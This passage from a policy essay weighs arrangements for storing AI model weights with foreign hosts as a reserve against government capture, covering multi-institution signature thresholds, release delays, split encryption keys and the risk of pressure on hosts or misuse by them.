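A body with many member states might also fail to agree on whom to help. Governments can share wheat seeds without endorsing one another, but releasing a powerful AI model to an opposition movement would mean taking sides. A rule requiring every member's consent would let one ally of the ruler block the release.

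### Giving several institutions the right to withdraw

A company could name in advance a few institutions, such as a court, a university and a public AI research institute, that could jointly withdraw the model if the company lost its independence. The vault's contract already allows something like this, because the ministry may transfer material on the depositor's instructions. But a captured company could cancel the instructions, so any change to them would have to require the agreement of most of the named institutions.

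Who could withdraw the reserve depends heavily on how many signatures are needed. Suppose a company names five institutions, and a takeover gives the ruler a 20 per cent chance of controlling each, independently of the others. The ones the ruler controls sign whatever the ruler wants, and the rest sign for the ruler's opponents.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that the ruler has enough | Chance that the opponents have enough |
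|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Requiring signatures from three of the five institutions looks best on these assumptions, but a ruler who controls one institution in a country will probably control the others there too. If three were in the same country, its ruler might get all the signatures needed in one day. No country should therefore have more than two, so that at least three would remain free if a ruler took control of those in any one country.

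Free institutions might also be too frightened to sign. If each had an even chance of declining, the opponents' chance of getting three signatures would fall from 94 per cent to 32 per cent. Requiring only two signatures would raise that chance to 66 per cent, but would also give the ruler a better chance of getting enough. Institutions would probably be more willing to sign if they had publicly agreed beforehand on what would count as a takeover, such as a cancelled election or a government's refusal to obey its highest court.

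However, a patient ruler could avoid meeting clear conditions like these. A government might hold every election on time while using AI to watch and intimidate its opponents. A broader condition, such as "loss of democratic control", would cover that case but invite disputes. If an elected government lawfully nationalised an AI company, the former directors might call it a coup and ask for the model.

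The strongest objection to letting outsiders withdraw a reserve is that a foreign institution could misjudge a crisis and give a powerful model to a losing candidate, an exiled general or a faction no better than the one in power. Most governments would find it hard to accept an agreement that let foreigners decide whether a government was still legitimate. They might agree more readily if the institutions could release only models whose weights were already public, or if an opposition group could use a model only on the host's computers, without taking the weights away.

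### Delays and a duty to refuse

A waiting period would give people time to object to a suspicious request. It would work best for deletion, because an honest company would usually lose little by waiting. If a company asked a host to delete a model, the host could tell the named institutions at once and wait 90 days before deleting it. The host could delete the model sooner if it had a dangerous flaw and the institutions agreed.

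A delay before releasing a copy would have greater drawbacks. A model that was three months behind the best ones when a crisis began would be about six months behind after a 90-day wait. The ruler could also use the time to arrest anyone likely to object. A wait of perhaps a few days would still let the host phone the depositor's representatives and check that they were free to speak.

The agreement could also require the host to refuse any request it had good reason to think was coerced. Company officers might agree on a secret phrase to use in a letter signed under threat, or they might be required to appear in person in the host country. A ruler could defeat both measures by holding an officer's family hostage, or by appointing a loyal officer who needed no threats.

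A duty to refuse also gives the host an excuse to turn down requests it merely dislikes. The Bank of England's refusal to release Venezuela's gold shows how the grounds can change. In 2018 the Bank cited money-laundering rules, whereas Mining Weekly's *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026) attributes its long refusal to Maduro's lack of recognised legitimacy. Both reasons may have been sound, but a depositor could not have predicted from the 2018 reason how long the refusal would last.

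An outside panel could decide disputed cases instead of the host. It would need members chosen in advance, a deadline of days or weeks, and a default outcome if it missed the deadline. For a deletion request, the default should be to keep the model. The right default for a release request is less clear, because a wrong release could be as harmful as a wrong refusal.

### Copies with several hosts

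Governments often disagree about whom to recognise. In April 2026 the United States was dealing with Rodríguez as Venezuela's legitimate authority, months before Britain decided to send an ambassador. In July 2025 Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government, a step the United States had refused to take. If hosts in several countries each held a copy of an AI model, the model's rightful users would need only one of those countries to recognise them.

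Having several hosts protects a model well against deletion but poorly against misuse, because the ruler would have to persuade every host to delete its copy but only one to release the model to the wrong people. Deposit agreements could reduce the risk of misuse by requiring the same three signatures at every host, although a host that ignored its agreement could still hand over an unencrypted copy.

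The hosts would also have to not all depend on the same powerful state. Three allies of the United States might all follow an American decision about whom to recognise, and all three might need American chips. Adding a host outside that alliance would make the reserve harder to suppress, but the depositor might fear that this host would steal the model.

### Pressure on the host, and misuse by it

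A ruler who could not get a valid signature might instead threaten the host's trade, defence or supply of chips. A host that gave in could claim that it was following the rule on returning property to its owner. The host could refuse more easily if the agreement plainly forbade it to act without the named institutions.

If the model were encrypted and the named institutions each held part of the key, the host could not give anyone a working model on its own. It could still destroy the drives, so a reserve would also need copies in other countries.

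The host might also want the model for itself. Norway has little reason to keep seeds that genebanks already share, but a government that held the weights of a secret and powerful model could use them in its army or intelligence services, and the depositor might never find out. The split key would prevent this while the model was in storage. But once the institutions had unlocked the model to run on the host's computers, the host's engineers might be able to copy the weights.

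Hosts can also benefit in less secretive ways. Cooper linked Britain's refusal to recognise Rodríguez to the pressure it wanted to keep on Venezuela, and the United States kept half of the Afghan reserves available for claims by American families. Both governments treated the assets partly as a means to their own ends, though neither simply took them. A host could do the same with an AI model by delaying its release until an opposition movement promised concessions.

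A host that misbehaved would damage its reputation. If Norway had kept ICARDA's boxes without good reason, more than a hundred other genebanks would have had cause to doubt their own agreements. A host that held models for only one or two companies would have far fewer depositors to lose, and might decide that a leading AI model was worth the harm to its reputation. Having many depositors would reduce this risk, though it would also make the reserve a more attractive target for thieves.
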